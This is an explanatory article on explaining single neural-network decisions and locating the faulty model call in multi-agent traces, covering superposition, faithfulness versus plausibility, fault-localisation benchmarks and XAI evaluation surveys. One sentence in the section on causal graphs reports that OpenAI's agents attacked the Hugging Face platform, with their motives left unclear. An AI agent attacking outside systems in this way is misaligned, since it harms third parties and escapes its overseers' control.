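# Explaining Individual Neural Network Decisions, Down to the Single Model Call

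## What explaining one decision of a neural network involves

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from numbers fitted to examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It takes an input, such as a photograph, a patient's record or a passage of text, and returns a label, a score or more text, but no readable account of how it produced that output. Explainable AI is the field of research that tries to provide that account, for a whole model or for a single decision.

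People want explanations of single decisions for different reasons. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, a chapter by Wallis and Shortliffe on medical advice programs, lists four: to find errors while building the program, to reassure users that its reasoning is logical, to persuade them that surprising advice is sound, and to teach them. An explanation can serve one of these purposes well and another badly. For example, an explanation that persuades a user may not help an engineer find a fault.

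### From input to output

A network consists of units, usually in layers, and each unit holds one number, its activation. In the input layer the activations are simply the input values. Every later unit computes its activation in two steps, which Thrun, in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, writes as

$$\text{net}_i=\sum_k w_{ik}\,x_k+\theta_i,\qquad x_i=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{net}_i}}$$

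The unit multiplies each incoming activation $x_k$ by a weight $w_{ik}$, then adds up the products and a constant, the bias $\theta_i$. A squashing function then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. With inputs 1 and 0.5, weights 2 and −1 and a bias of −0.5, the sum is 1 and the activation about 0.73. Many newer networks instead use a simpler function, the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

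*Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (Samek, Montavon and colleagues, 2020) writes a deep network as a chain of such layers, $f(x)=f_L(\dots f_1(x))$. The weights and biases stay fixed after training, while the activations are computed anew for each input. Explaining one decision therefore requires the activations for that input as well as the weights that produced them, since the activations mean little on their own.

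A language model is a network of this kind with extra layers that move information between positions in the text. It reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each run of the network from input to output, called a forward pass, produces a probability for each token that could come next. Software then draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. This repeats until the software draws an end marker or the reply reaches a length limit. A model call is one request and its complete response, so a call that returns 200 tokens usually takes about 200 forward passes.

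The random draw matters for explanation. Suppose that at the decisive point the network gives "approve" a probability of 0.73 and "reject" 0.27. Repeat the draw from that point a hundred times and around 27 of the replies will go the other way. An explanation of the network can account for the 0.73, but nothing inside the network accounts for which token the draw then picked. (Some systems always take the most probable token, which removes this source of variation.)

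Suppose a company's payment system makes five model calls for each invoice. The first extracts the supplier, invoice number and amount; the second collects related records; the third decides whether to approve the invoice; the fourth schedules the payment; and the fifth writes a confirmation. The third call approves a duplicate invoice, even though its context, meaning the text the model receives with the request, includes the record of the earlier payment. The context also states that the supplier is trusted and that a manager marked the payment urgent. The company pays twice and has to find out why the call approved the duplicate.

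### Why the numbers cannot simply be read

Anyone who runs the model on their own machines can save every activation from that third call, but the complete record would be close to useless as it stands, partly because of its size. Large language models have billions of weights, and each forward pass computes a new set of activations, so even a short reply produces far more numbers than a person could read.

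A network's decision would still be hard to explain with fewer numbers, because individual units do not correspond to concepts. Thrun observed that in a network with distributed representations, a single hidden unit (one between input and output) typically stands for no clear, logical entity. The urgency of a payment might appear as a slight rise in hundreds of units and a slight fall in others, with no single unit representing "urgent".

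Conversely, many units are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) offers an explanation. It treats a feature, which is a property of the input such as the colour red or a dog's snout, as a direction in the space of activations, which is a fixed pattern of rises and falls across the units. A layer of $n$ units has room for only $n$ directions at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses these extra directions to represent more features than it has dimensions. This causes interference, because one active feature looks like faint activity in others.

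"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network small enough to inspect completely, trained to compress five features of differing importance into two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were dense, meaning active on most inputs, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent from 80% of inputs, the network stored four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Rare features seldom occur together, so they seldom interfere with each other, and the network recovers its inputs better by letting features share dimensions than by dropping some of them.

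*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through an even smaller case, which can be applied to the invoice with invented labels. A single number stores two features, $h=f_1-f_2$, where $f_1$ is 1 if the text mentions a trusted supplier and $f_2$ is 1 if it mentions urgency. A value of 1 then means "trusted", −1 means "urgent" and 0 means neither. But $h$ is also 0 when both are present, and no later calculation on $h$ can distinguish the two cases. If each feature occurs independently with probability $p$, both occur together with probability $p^2$. At $p=0.01$ that is one input in ten thousand, and a decoder that treats positive and negative values separately recovers about 99% of each feature's variance, by the formula $1-p/(1-p)$. A linear decoder, which can only scale and shift $h$, recovers at most half, however rare the features are. An investigator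 using a linear tool could therefore conclude that the network lacks a feature it actually stores.

A polysemantic unit does not by itself prove superposition. Shi and colleagues give the example of two features, each stored on its own unit, whose directions are then both rotated by 45 degrees. Both units now respond to both features, but the two directions are still at right angles, so the features don't interfere with each other. Elhage and colleagues also call it very unclear which of their toy results generalise to real networks. In a trained language model, the features aren't known in advance, so the researcher must estimate them as well as their directions.

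### Four questions about one wrong payment

The company will probably ask first which call produced the error. Engineers call this search fault localisation, and the natural place to start is the trace, the record of every call's input, output and tool results. Here the first two calls worked properly. The error came from the third call, which returned "approve" even though its input included the record of the earlier payment. The last two calls acted on that approval, and nothing in their inputs suggested it was wrong. The trace contains the third call's input and output, but nothing from the computation between them.

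Another question is which parts of the input mattered. Someone could delete the sentence about urgency, run the call again several times and see whether the approvals stop. If they do, the company knows that the answer depended on that sentence, and it could stop passing such remarks to the model.

The computation that took place is still unknown. The network may never have compared the two invoice numbers, with trust and urgency being enough for an approval. Or it may have registered the match but given more weight to the urgency. Deleting the sentence could end the approvals in either case, but the first fault requires adding a duplicate check, while the second requires giving more weight to the existing one. Distinguishing between them requires examining the activations, and probably changing them, because finding information in a network does not show that the network used it. Shi and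 colleagues treat these as different grades of claim, with "some decoder can read the feature" near the bottom and "the account predicts behaviour that it was not fitted to" at the top.

Another question is why training produced that computation. In the company's example, urgent invoices from trusted suppliers may nearly always have been genuine in the training data. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes a real model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients who also had asthma. Asthma patients in the data did survive more often, because they had received more aggressive treatment. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to treat first would have withdrawn the care that made the prediction true. A full description of the model's arithmetic would show that asthma lowered the predicted risk, but not that the reason was the hospital's past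 treatment of these patients. Lipton also remarks that researchers do not understand why the training procedures for deep networks work as well as they do, which makes this the hardest of the four questions to answer in general.

### What expert systems could report

The problem is older than today's networks. MYCIN, a 1970s program that advised physicians on infections, used if-then rules collected from medical experts. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, describes how the program kept a tree of every goal it pursued, with the rules it tried for each and why any of them failed. When MYCIN asked for a fact, a physician could type WHY to see the rule that needed it. Typing HOW showed the numbered rules behind an earlier conclusion, or the reply "You said so" if the physician had supplied the fact. The printed rules were the steps the program had carried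 out, but MYCIN could not explain why a rule was there. Clancey found this gap when he tried to teach students with MYCIN's rules, as he describes in *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*. One rule forbids tetracycline for children under eight because the drug settles in developing bones and blackens the permanent teeth, but the rule base did not include that reason.

Neural networks had no rules to print, so researchers tried to extract some. *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules* (Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, 1995) reviewed these attempts and warned that networks might not reach their full potential without some capacity for explanation. Thrun's method proved mathematically that each rule held for the network. He tried it on a network of thirteen units that modelled a robot arm, to find which joint positions were safe and which would drive the arm into its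 table. The first hundred rules covered 47.8% of the possible positions, and ten thousand covered 84.4%. The rules became narrower near the boundary between safe and unsafe positions, and no finite number would have covered every position. Ten thousand rules are hardly easier to read than a network of thirteen units, and Thrun conceded that networks may be "their own best description".

### Kinds of explanation

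Surveys such as Adadi and Berrada's (2018) classify explanations by how much of the model they cover and by whether they are built into the model or produced afterwards. A global explanation describes the model's behaviour as a whole. One global method that Samek and colleagues describe searches for the input that gives the highest possible output. In the invented company, that input would be something like the ideal invoice for approval. They note that such a prototype does little to explain a particular case near the decision boundary. A local explanation covers a single case, such as the approval of one invoice.

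A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied to a model after training. An intrinsically interpretable model instead has a decision rule that people can follow directly. Lipton's strict test for this is simulatability, which requires that a person be able to take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation in reasonable time. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, a 2026 comparison of such models, limits the depth of its decision trees for this reason. A very long rule list or a very deep tree fails the test just as a neural network does, so the type of model does not guarantee simulatability.

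*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that people should build interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. This is plainly right for part of the invoice problem, because a single line of ordinary code can compare an invoice number with past payments, and nobody would need a theory to explain it. Companies use language models for the rest of the work, such as reading free text, where nobody has a short rule to write down. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) cautions that the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" also needs testing. Researchers had made this claim about attention, a mechanism whose weights seem to show which words a model relies on, until later studies cast doubt on that reading.

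The same paper distinguishes two qualities that are easy to confuse. An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Suppose the payment model is asked why it approved the invoice, and it generates the answer that the supplier was trusted and the matter was urgent. Any accountant would find that believable, but it might be false if the network approved the invoice because of its layout. An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. A printout of every activation and weight matches the computation exactly but convinces nobody. Jacovi and Goldberg worry that a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing but unfaithful explanation, will take that explanation for the program's real reasoning.

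People's ratings of an explanation measure how convincing it is, not whether it correctly describes what the model relied on. Checking whether explanations help users make better decisions does not test this either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation and would make better decisions, even though every highlight would misrepresent what the model relied on.

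They propose grading how faithful a method is, for a given model and task or for a group of similar inputs, instead of treating every imperfect explanation as worthless. Any explanation shorter than the computation leaves something out, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and a critic who looks for a counterexample will find one. An explanation of the duplicate payment could still be good enough to act on if it holds for invoices much like this one, even if the same method fails on the company's other paperwork.

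## Locating the faulty call in recorded runs

The invoice system makes five calls, so an engineer can read the whole trace and find the wrong approval within minutes. Traces of larger systems can have more than a hundred steps. Several steps may contain mistakes, some of them harmless, so fault localisation needs a rule for identifying the mistake that caused the failure. The usual rule is counterfactual. It selects the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success.

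Most of the research concerns agents. An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as a web search or a message to another agent, and reads the result before choosing the next. Each action is one step of the trace and usually comes from one model call.

### The test for a decisive error

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, write a run as $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,a_1,\dots,s_T)$, where $s_t$ is the state of the system at step $t$ and $a_t$ is the action an agent then takes. $Z(\tau)$ is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it succeeds. To test a mistaken step, one keeps everything before it, replaces $a_t$ with a correct action and considers the resulting run $\tau^{(t)}$. The mistake is a decisive error if

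$$Z(\tau)=1\quad\text{and}\quad Z(\tau^{(t)})=0$$

If several mistakes pass the test, the earliest counts as the cause. In the invoice system, changing the third call's "approve" to "reject" stops the second payment. Blocking the payment at the fourth call would also stop it, but that call correctly followed the approval it received, so it made no mistake. Rewriting the fifth call's confirmation doesn't stop the payment, because the money has already gone.

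Which step counts as the decisive error can depend on what happens after the corrected step. Zhang and colleagues assume that the later actions change as needed to be correct too. *Who Broke the System?* (Xia, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead lets the same agents continue from the corrected step, faults included. Suppose the invoice system's first call had misread the supplier's name, the second had corrected it, and the third had approved the duplicate. If we correct the name in the first call and assume that everything afterwards goes right, the run succeeds, so the misread name is the decisive error. If the same model handles the later calls again, the third will probably still approve the duplicate, which makes the approval the decisive error.

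This matters because the labels in the main benchmark may have the same problem. Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) object in *Diagnosing with Insights* that those labels typically mark the first step with a potential mistake, even though a capable system may repair that mistake later. Their diagnostic tool looks for the error whose later effects best explain the bad outcome, even if it isn't the earliest one.

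Some failures have no decisive step under the rule that Xia and colleagues use. Suppose the third call approves the duplicate invoice, and the fourth call has a fault that makes it pay every invoice, approved or not. Both calls are faulty, but correcting only one of them would not prevent the payment. If the third call had rejected the invoice, the fourth would have paid it anyway, and if the fourth had worked properly, it would have followed the third call's approval and paid.

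### How often models find the right step

Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the logs of 127 systems that had failed at questions requiring web searches and other tools. It contains 184 failures. Teams of agents assembled by an algorithm produced 126 of them, with logs of at most ten steps, and Magentic-One, a hand-built system whose logs average about 50 steps, produced the other 58. Three experts labelled the responsible agent and the decisive step in each failure, which took them 84 hours in all. Each was initially unsure about 15% to 30% of the labels, and they reached agreement on those cases through discussion.

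The researchers then asked language models to find the same steps in three ways. In the all-at-once method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the step-by-step method, it reads the log in order and stops at the first step it judges to be a mistake. In binary search, it decides which half of the log contains the mistake and repeats this on that half until one step remains. The main experiments used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The table gives the average accuracy over both kinds of log, with and without the correct answer to the original question.

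| Method | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |
| All-at-once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| Binary search | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Step-by-step | 32.1% | 14.2% |

The best results in the paper's summary are 53.5% for agents and 14.2% for steps, but no single method achieved both. The step figure is only slightly better than guessing. On the short logs, when the model did not have the correct answer, all three methods found the right step less often than random guessing. On logs of 93 to 130 steps, accuracy was close to zero.

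Newer methods do better, but long logs remain hard. Bi and colleagues' tool, tested with GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2, found the labelled step in 25% to 78% of the short logs and 22% to 34% of the long ones. In Xia and colleagues' method, AgentLocate, a language model judge first proposes which agent and step were at fault. Three evaluators, which are the same model with different instructions, then review the proposal, and each gives a location and a confidence between 0 and 1. The method selects the location with the highest total confidence. The researchers use these reviews to train the judge further, and the retrained judge makes the final predictions without the evaluators.

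With Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, as judge, AgentLocate identified the right agent in 69% of the short logs and the right step in 38%. The plain all-at-once method with the same model got 31% and 19%. For the long logs, the figures were 62.5% and 16.7%, and step accuracy rose to 37.5% when the judge read the logs step by step. These percentages are consistent with test sets of 42 short and 24 long logs, so a single long log changes the result by about four percentage points.

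The judge in AgentLocate predicts from the log what correcting a step would have done. It doesn't run the counterfactual test by correcting the step and rerunning the system. Its instructions also require it to name one agent even if none made an obvious mistake, so a confident answer isn't evidence that the failure had a single cause. Xia and colleagues found that the agents their judge most often wrongly blamed were those that check results or retrieve information late in a run. They suggest that earlier mistakes first become visible there, and that the judge takes the symptom for the cause.

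Duan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RecordRoute*, report a much higher figure with a much simpler tool. RecordRoute has no language model in it. It weighs how often words, word pairs and short strings of characters appear in each record of a trace, turns these into a list of numbers $\phi_i$, and gives record $i$ the score $w\cdot\phi_i$. Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that the faulty record $i$ in a trace outscores every other record $j$, using the penalty

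$$\log\left(1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi_i-w\cdot\phi_j)}\right)$$

The penalty is close to zero when the faulty record scores well above the others and grows when it scores below them. On Who&When Pro, a benchmark of 6,257 failures caused by deliberately inserted errors, the highest-scoring record was the right one 90.86% of the time. On two sets of naturally occurring failures, it was right 27.06% and 37.46% of the time. When Duan and colleagues tested the method on inserted errors in software frameworks absent from its training data, it was right 49.03% of the time, while always naming the last step would have been right 49.38% of the time.

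RecordRoute still found 86.75% of the inserted errors after the researchers removed the task descriptions and masked the content words. The errors probably leave traces in the form of the text that a word counter can detect without following the task. That could be enough for a company that only wants to know which record to open, but it also means that a tool can locate a fault accurately without explaining the reasoning that led to it, beyond labeling the type of error.

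Even those labels can vary with the judge. In *MAESTRO*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 12 multi-agent systems and found that about 75% of failures were silent, meaning the system returned a plausible but unusable answer without an error message. They then had three other models judge the runs, giving each the final answers, the correct answers and the same list of failure types. The judges often agreed on whether a run had failed but disagreed on how. In one run, the system replied that its tools could not determine the country of a member of the Gujarat Legislative Assembly and the Indian parliament. One judge classed this as an empty prediction and another as a wrong fact. An engineer would look for missing information in the first case and incorrect information in the second. The study compared the judges on the type of failure, but not on which step caused it.

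### A call as a node in a causal graph

Better judges and larger benchmarks will probably raise these scores, but even a perfect score would leave the faulty call unexplained, because the counterfactual test only identifies which call was at fault.

Bi and colleagues turn each trace into a graph, with a node for every step and arrows showing which steps depend on which. The counterfactual test treats a run in the same way, whether or not anyone draws the graph. In a causal graph, each node has a value and a mechanism that computes the value from its inputs. For the third call in the invoice system, one can write

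$$a_3=g(c_3,u_3)$$

where $c_3$ is the context the call received, $u_3$ stands for the random draws that picked its tokens, and $g$ is the whole computation that produced the reply $a_3$. The test sets $a_3$ to "reject" by hand and follows the consequences through the fourth and fifth calls. In that corrected run, $g$ plays no part in the third step. The result therefore shows that the reply mattered, and it would be the same for any $g$ that had returned "approve", whether the network never compared the invoice numbers or noticed the match and overruled it.

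Many traces also contain reasoning text that the model wrote before its answer. This text can be very useful to an engineer, but it is part of the call's output, and the localisation test cannot show whether it describes the computation correctly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, met a similar limit when it investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. METR could establish from the logs which agents took part, but its August 2026 report gave only a hedged account of their motives.

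Choosing the earliest step can also hide a pattern. Ma and colleagues describe runs in which one agent found the right answer and another, responsible for revising the plan, kept rejecting it until time ran out. Accepting the answer at any of those points would have ended the run successfully, so the test picks the first rejection. But the engineer needs to know why the agent rejected a correct answer every time, and the later rejections are just as informative about that as the first.

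### Rerunning the third call

The company can learn much more about its third call without examining the network's internals. The simplest experiment is to send the recorded input to the same model 20 times, with the same settings, and count the wrong approvals. Rerunning the whole system would be less informative. Ma and colleagues ran each of their systems at least 20 times and found that the same agents usually exchanged messages, but often in a different order. In a full rerun, the third call might therefore receive a different input, and the company could not tell whether the input or random sampling had changed the answer.

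Suppose 1 of the 20 reruns approves the duplicate. The call usually handles this invoice correctly, and the original approval was probably an unlucky draw. If 19 of the 20 approve it, the model has a stable tendency to get this input wrong, and luck explains very little. (The original approval should stay out of the count, because the company is only running the experiment because of it.)

Twenty reruns are enough to separate these two cases but not to measure the error rate precisely. With 1 wrong approval in 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.1% to 25%; with 19, it runs from about 75% to 99.9%. Even 20 correct answers would not rule out the call as the source of the fault, because a call with a true error rate of 5% would still get all 20 right about 36% of the time.

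The right repair depends on how often the call is wrong. A company could make each decision three times and go with the majority. If the call is wrong 5% of the time and the draws are independent, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If the call is wrong 95% of the time, voting makes the error rate slightly worse, raising it to more than 99%.

Two further experiments can help find the source of a stable error. An engineer can correct the input, for example by listing the earlier payment first and removing the remarks about trust and urgency, and then run the call another 20 times. The engineer can also send the original input to a different model. The table shows invented results as the number of wrong approvals out of 20.

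| Recorded input | Corrected input | Recorded input, other model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | An unlucky draw |
| 19 | 1 | 18 | A context that misleads both models |
| 19 | 18 | 1 | A tendency of this model, even with a clear context |
| 19 | 1 | 2 | A weakness of this model for this kind of context |

These readings may be wrong. Two models trained on similar text may share a bias, so both can fail even when the context is sound. A corrected input may also differ from the original in several ways, which makes it hard to know which change helped. Still, the results would be enough for the company to decide whether to take a majority vote, rewrite the context or switch models.

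The reruns would not explain how the network reached "approve", because they only measure how often $g$ returns each answer to a given input.

An error inside a call may come from the systems that run the network rather than from the network itself. In September 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *A postmortem of three recent issues*, describing three bugs that had made Claude's replies worse during August and early September. A routing error sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs, and in its worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A faulty configuration on some servers occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a reply to an English question could contain Thai or Chinese characters. The third bug was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip, and it corrupted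 the step that picks out the most probable tokens.

All three faults lay in the software that runs the models. To an outside observer, they would have looked like mistakes by the model, since the input was fine and the output was not. Reruns could easily have misled an investigator, because the same request could work once and fail the next time, as can also happen with random sampling. In the equation above, $g$ therefore has to include the routing, the chips and the code that selects tokens as well as the network. A company that suspects such a fault can repeat the reruns on other servers, or with another provider of the same model, and should record which server handled each request if it can.

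### Comparing many runs

Traces from many tasks can show which kinds of mistake tend to accompany failure. In *From Features to Actions*, Chaduvula, Ho and colleagues (2026) argue that agents need this kind of explanation instead of feature attribution, which scores each part of an input by its contribution to one output. They first applied attribution to two conventional classifiers that sort job advertisements into IT and other work. The ranking of influential words stayed fairly stable when the input changed slightly, with a rank correlation of 0.86 for the simpler classifier and 0.61 for the other.

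The agent experiment used traces of 50 airline customer-service tasks. GPT-5 read each trace without being told whether the task had succeeded, and marked whether the agent had broken any of six rules. One rule required the agent to track the task's state consistently. GPT-5 found violations of this rule in 52.6% of the failed runs and 19.4% of the successful ones. Runs that broke this rule succeeded 37.5% of the time, compared with 73.5% for the rest. The paper's summary reports this difference of 36 percentage points as a 49% reduction, which is a relative figure.

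The percentages come from few runs. They match 10 violations in 19 failed runs and 6 in 31 successful ones, though the paper elsewhere counts 22 failures and 28 successes. Chaduvula and colleagues also acknowledge that the result is a correlation. A complicated booking could make an agent both lose track and fail, without the first causing the second. Flags like this can be misleading, as with the rule against incorrect tool calls. Runs that broke it succeeded more often than the others, 70% of the time against 57%, possibly because those agents were attempting more complicated operations.

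The comparison with attribution is weaker than it sounds, because the researchers applied SHAP, a common attribution method, to a small statistical model rather than to the language model. They had trained the small model to predict success from the six rule violations. SHAP ranked the rules by their influence on those predictions, but it used neither the text the agent had read nor the network that had read it. It could not have located the faulty step in a trace, so its failure to do so is weak evidence about attribution in general.

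For the invoice, the trace leads to the third call, and attribution on that call's input might then point to the sentence about urgency.

### Splitting the work into smaller calls

One way to handle a call that is hard to explain is to split it into smaller calls. Wu, Terry and Cai argued for this in *AI Chains* (2022), which describes a tool for building a task out of several prompts, where each prompt's output becomes the next one's input. People can read and edit the intermediate results. In a study with 20 participants, users found chains more transparent and easier to control than a single prompt, and they could test one part of a chain separately when something went wrong.

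Reppert and colleagues took the idea further in *Iterated Decomposition* (2023). A person reads the trace of a failed run, finds the component that failed, and improves it by splitting it up, giving it more context or asking for written reasoning. They do this without examining the inside of the network. When the method was used on questions about scientific papers, accuracy rose from 25% to 65% for describing the placebo in a clinical trial, from 53% to 70% for judging whether participants had followed their treatment, and from 38% to 69% for answering questions about papers on language processing.

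The same approach would fix much of the invoice problem. The third call could become three steps: a call that reads the invoice number, ordinary code that compares it with past payments, and a call that considers everything else. If the numbers match, the code stops the payment, and anyone can check the extracted number against the invoice. Smaller calls also let the company withhold information from a step. Because the code receives only the invoice numbers, the remark about urgency cannot affect the comparison, which is more certain than any explanation produced afterward.

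This reply is limited because splitting a call replaces one unexplained computation with several, and the network stays the same size even though each task is smaller. Small calls are easier to accept because people can often check the answers, and then they may not need to know how the model produced them. Checking works for reading an invoice number, but not for deciding whether a vaguely worded letter from a supplier amounts to a dispute, where two careful accountants might disagree and there is no simpler step to hand over to code.

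More calls also mean longer traces. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, all three methods became less accurate as the logs grew, so a system of many small calls may be easier to check at each point but harder to search when something fails. Extra steps also do not reliably improve results. Ma and colleagues compared a system that divides tasks into subtasks with a simpler one designed for looking up information. The simpler system averaged 70.6% accuracy, while the system that divides tasks averaged 48.3% and had more than ten times the median cost. The two differed in other ways too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of dividing tasks. Reppert and colleagues improved results by splitting particular calls that a person had already seen fail, and a company would probably do better to copy that than to divide every call.

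## What surveys of the explanation literature have found

Once the payment company knows that the third call was at fault, it can choose among hundreds of published methods for explaining a network's decisions. Several research groups have surveyed these publications, at first mainly to sort the methods and later to count how many authors had tested theirs. Such surveys can show what researchers attempt and what they check, but not whether any explanation is true. That requires applying the method to a model and comparing the result with what the model computed.

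### Adadi and Berrada's review

Adadi and Berrada's *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) came out when interest in explainable AI was growing fast. DARPA, the US military's research agency, had started a programme of 11 projects on the subject in 2017. The European Union's data protection law, which many people read as creating a "right to explanation" of automated decisions, took effect in May 2018.

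Adadi and Berrada searched six databases and preprints for work from 2004 to 2018. Their search combined words such as "interpretable", "transparency" and "black box" with terms such as "machine learning" and "classifier", using titles, abstracts and keywords. They also followed up the selected papers' references and later papers that cited them, ending up with 381 papers. Their discussion concentrates on papers with many citations or good coverage of a topic, so it is a better guide to the well-known methods of 2018 than to everything researchers had tried.

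The review gives four overlapping reasons for wanting an explanation. The first is to justify a decision by giving the reasons for a particular outcome, especially a surprising one, rather than describing how the system decides in general. The second is to control the system by exposing flaws before they do damage. The third is to improve it, which is easier when people know why it produced a given output. The fourth is to discover something new. For example, people would like to learn the strategy of AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go and plays much better than any person. According to Adadi and Berrada, how much explanation a system needs depends on how opaque it is and how serious its errors are. A system that diagnoses patients needs more explanation than one that picks advertisements, which can manage with very little.

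Adadi and Berrada use the two distinctions already described, built-in versus post-hoc and global versus local, and add a third. A model-specific method works for only one type of model, while a model-agnostic method works for any type, usually because it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Most of the papers in the review described model-agnostic methods, which Adadi and Berrada divide into four families. The last column shows how each family applies to the invoice.

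| Family | What the methods produce | Possible result for the duplicate invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Visualisation | A plot of how the output varies with an input, or a simple stand-in for the model | A curve of the approval probability against the amount |
| Knowledge extraction | Rules, or a smaller model trained to imitate the original | "Approve if the supplier is trusted and the matter is urgent" |
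| Influence methods | A score for how strongly each input or component affects the output | A high score for the sentence about urgency |
| Example-based explanation | Typical cases, or altered versions of the case | The smallest change that would lead to a rejection |

The families aren't tidy. Simple stand-in models count as visualisation, although they could equally count as extracted knowledge. The influence methods include layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes scores backwards through a network's layers and so can't work on a model whose internals are inaccessible. More important for the company, Adadi and Berrada point out that there is no theoretical guarantee that a simple stand-in represents the complex model. The extracted rule in the table might describe the network badly even if it describes the stand-in perfectly.

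The review found few methods for evaluating explanations. It relies on a three-level scheme by Doshi-Velez and Kim. At the top level, experts use the explanations in their real work. At the second, lay people use them for a simplified version of the task. The third level takes the fewest resources because it involves no people and relies on a computed measure, such as the length of the explanation. It is most appropriate when earlier experiments have shown that people can use explanations of that kind.

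Adadi and Berrada also found that few papers considered the people who would receive the explanations. They summarise Miller's review of what philosophers and psychologists know about how people explain things to each other. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another. They expect one or two causes, selected from many, and when explaining something themselves, they adapt the explanation to what the listener already knows. The accountant at the payment company would ask why the call approved the invoice instead of rejecting it as a duplicate, and a list of scores for every word in the context doesn't answer that.

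### Other surveys and the meaning of "interpretability"

Guidotti and colleagues, in another survey of the period, sorted methods by the problem they solve. A method may replace the whole model with an interpretable one that imitates it, describe a particular property of the model, explain a single outcome, or build an interpretable model from the start. Adadi and Berrada objected that this survey concentrated on how the methods work and left out how to evaluate them. Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, later applied Guidotti's scheme to 312 papers that each introduced a method. They found that 64% explained single outcomes, so most of this research addresses the kind of question the company is asking.

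The surveys don't agree on their basic terms. Adadi and Berrada use "interpretability" and "explainability" to mean roughly the same thing, as do Nauta and colleagues, but Barredo Arrieta and colleagues distinguish between them. Lipton had already made a more serious complaint in 2016, that researchers called models interpretable without saying what they meant. He argued that either everyone agreed on a definition that nobody had written down or the word had no settled meaning, and from his reading of the literature, he leaned towards the latter.

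Lipton's main example is the common claim that linear models, which multiply each input by a weight and add up the results, are more interpretable than deep networks. The claim is true if "interpretable" means that researchers understand the training procedure, since they can prove that training a linear model converges to a unique solution. But linear models with very many inputs fail his simulatability test, as deep networks do. Individual weights can also be misleading. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the other inputs include old age, infancy and weak immunity.

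Lipton asks authors to fix a definition of interpretability before they claim it. For explanations produced after the fact, he asks them to state an objective and show evidence that the explanation achieves it. Without that evidence, developers might adjust explanations until they satisfy users, whether or not the explanations are true. He compares this to university admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

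### How authors test their explanations

Later papers often cite Adadi and Berrada's review for a figure on evaluation. In Nauta and colleagues' words, only 5% of the papers in the review "evaluated their interpretable machine learning method and quantified its relevance". By that wording, a paper that reported only interviews with a few users might not count toward the 5%.

For their survey, Nauta and colleagues searched the titles of papers from twelve large computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020 and found 606 papers. They removed workshop papers, tutorials and work that did not concern explanations of machine learning models. Of the remaining 361 papers, 312 introduced a new method. Among these 312, 33% gave only anecdotal evidence, meaning a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% measured some property of the explanations. Only 22% included a user study, and fewer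 than a quarter of those studies used experts in the relevant field. Nauta and colleagues read the main text of each paper but not the appendices, so they may have missed some tests.

The 58% includes papers that did not measure faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues distinguish twelve properties of a good explanation. "Correctness" is their name for faithfulness, and "coherence" means agreement with what people already know or believe, which is close to plausibility. Of the 181 papers with measurements, 73 covered only one property, often coherence. Overall, the papers most often measured coherence and "output-completeness", and measured correctness noticeably less often.

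Output-completeness describes how well an explanation accounts for the model's outputs. A typical test checks whether a set of extracted rules makes the same predictions as the network. A rule can get a perfect score on this test and still give the wrong reason for the network's decisions. For example, if every trusted supplier uses the same invoice template and nobody else does, a rule that approves trusted suppliers will reproduce all the approvals of a network that relies only on the template.

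In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) looked only at tests with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in the research database Scopus, then narrowed these to 253 whose titles or abstracts mentioned some kind of testing with people. Three people assessed each of the 253. They set aside 16 as off topic and found that 128 of the remaining 237 included a human study. Those 128 papers are 0.7% of the original 18,254.

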